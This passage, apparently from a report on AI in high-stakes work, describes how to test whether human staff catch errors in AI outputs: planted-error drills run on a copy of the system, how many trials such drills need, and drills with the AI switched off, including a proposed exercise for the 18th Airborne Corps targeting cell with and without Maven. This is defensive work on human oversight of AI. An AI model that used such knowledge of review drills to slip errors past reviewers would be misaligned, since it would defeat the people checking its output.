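| Finish in time | Use the busiest realistic workload and night staffing | Cases completed before the deadline |

A test of whether staff can spot the system's errors needs correct output as much as planted errors, because staff could otherwise pass by rejecting everything. Organisers should run the test on a copy of the system, using past events, so that a planted error can't reach the public or a weapon.

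A drill with only a few planted errors is weak evidence of how well reviewers catch them. If reviewers catch all 10, they could still be missing up to about 26% of such errors, at the usual 95% confidence level. If they catch all 60 in a longer series, that upper limit falls to about 5%.

Armed forces already jam GPS in exercises to practise working without it. The 2022 weather experiment was similar to a drill with the AI switched off, because one group worked without the machine-learning products. But everyone used the same website, so the organisers had to trust that group not to look at the products. The group's members also hadn't spent years depending on them. The experiment therefore showed what the AI added, but not how well forecasters who depend on it would cope after losing it.

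The 18th Airborne Corps could learn more by giving its 20-person targeting cell one exercise with Maven and a similar one without it. The existing comparison with the 2,000-person cell of 2003 shows how much work Maven may save. An exercise without Maven would show how many targets those 20 people could still review properly.
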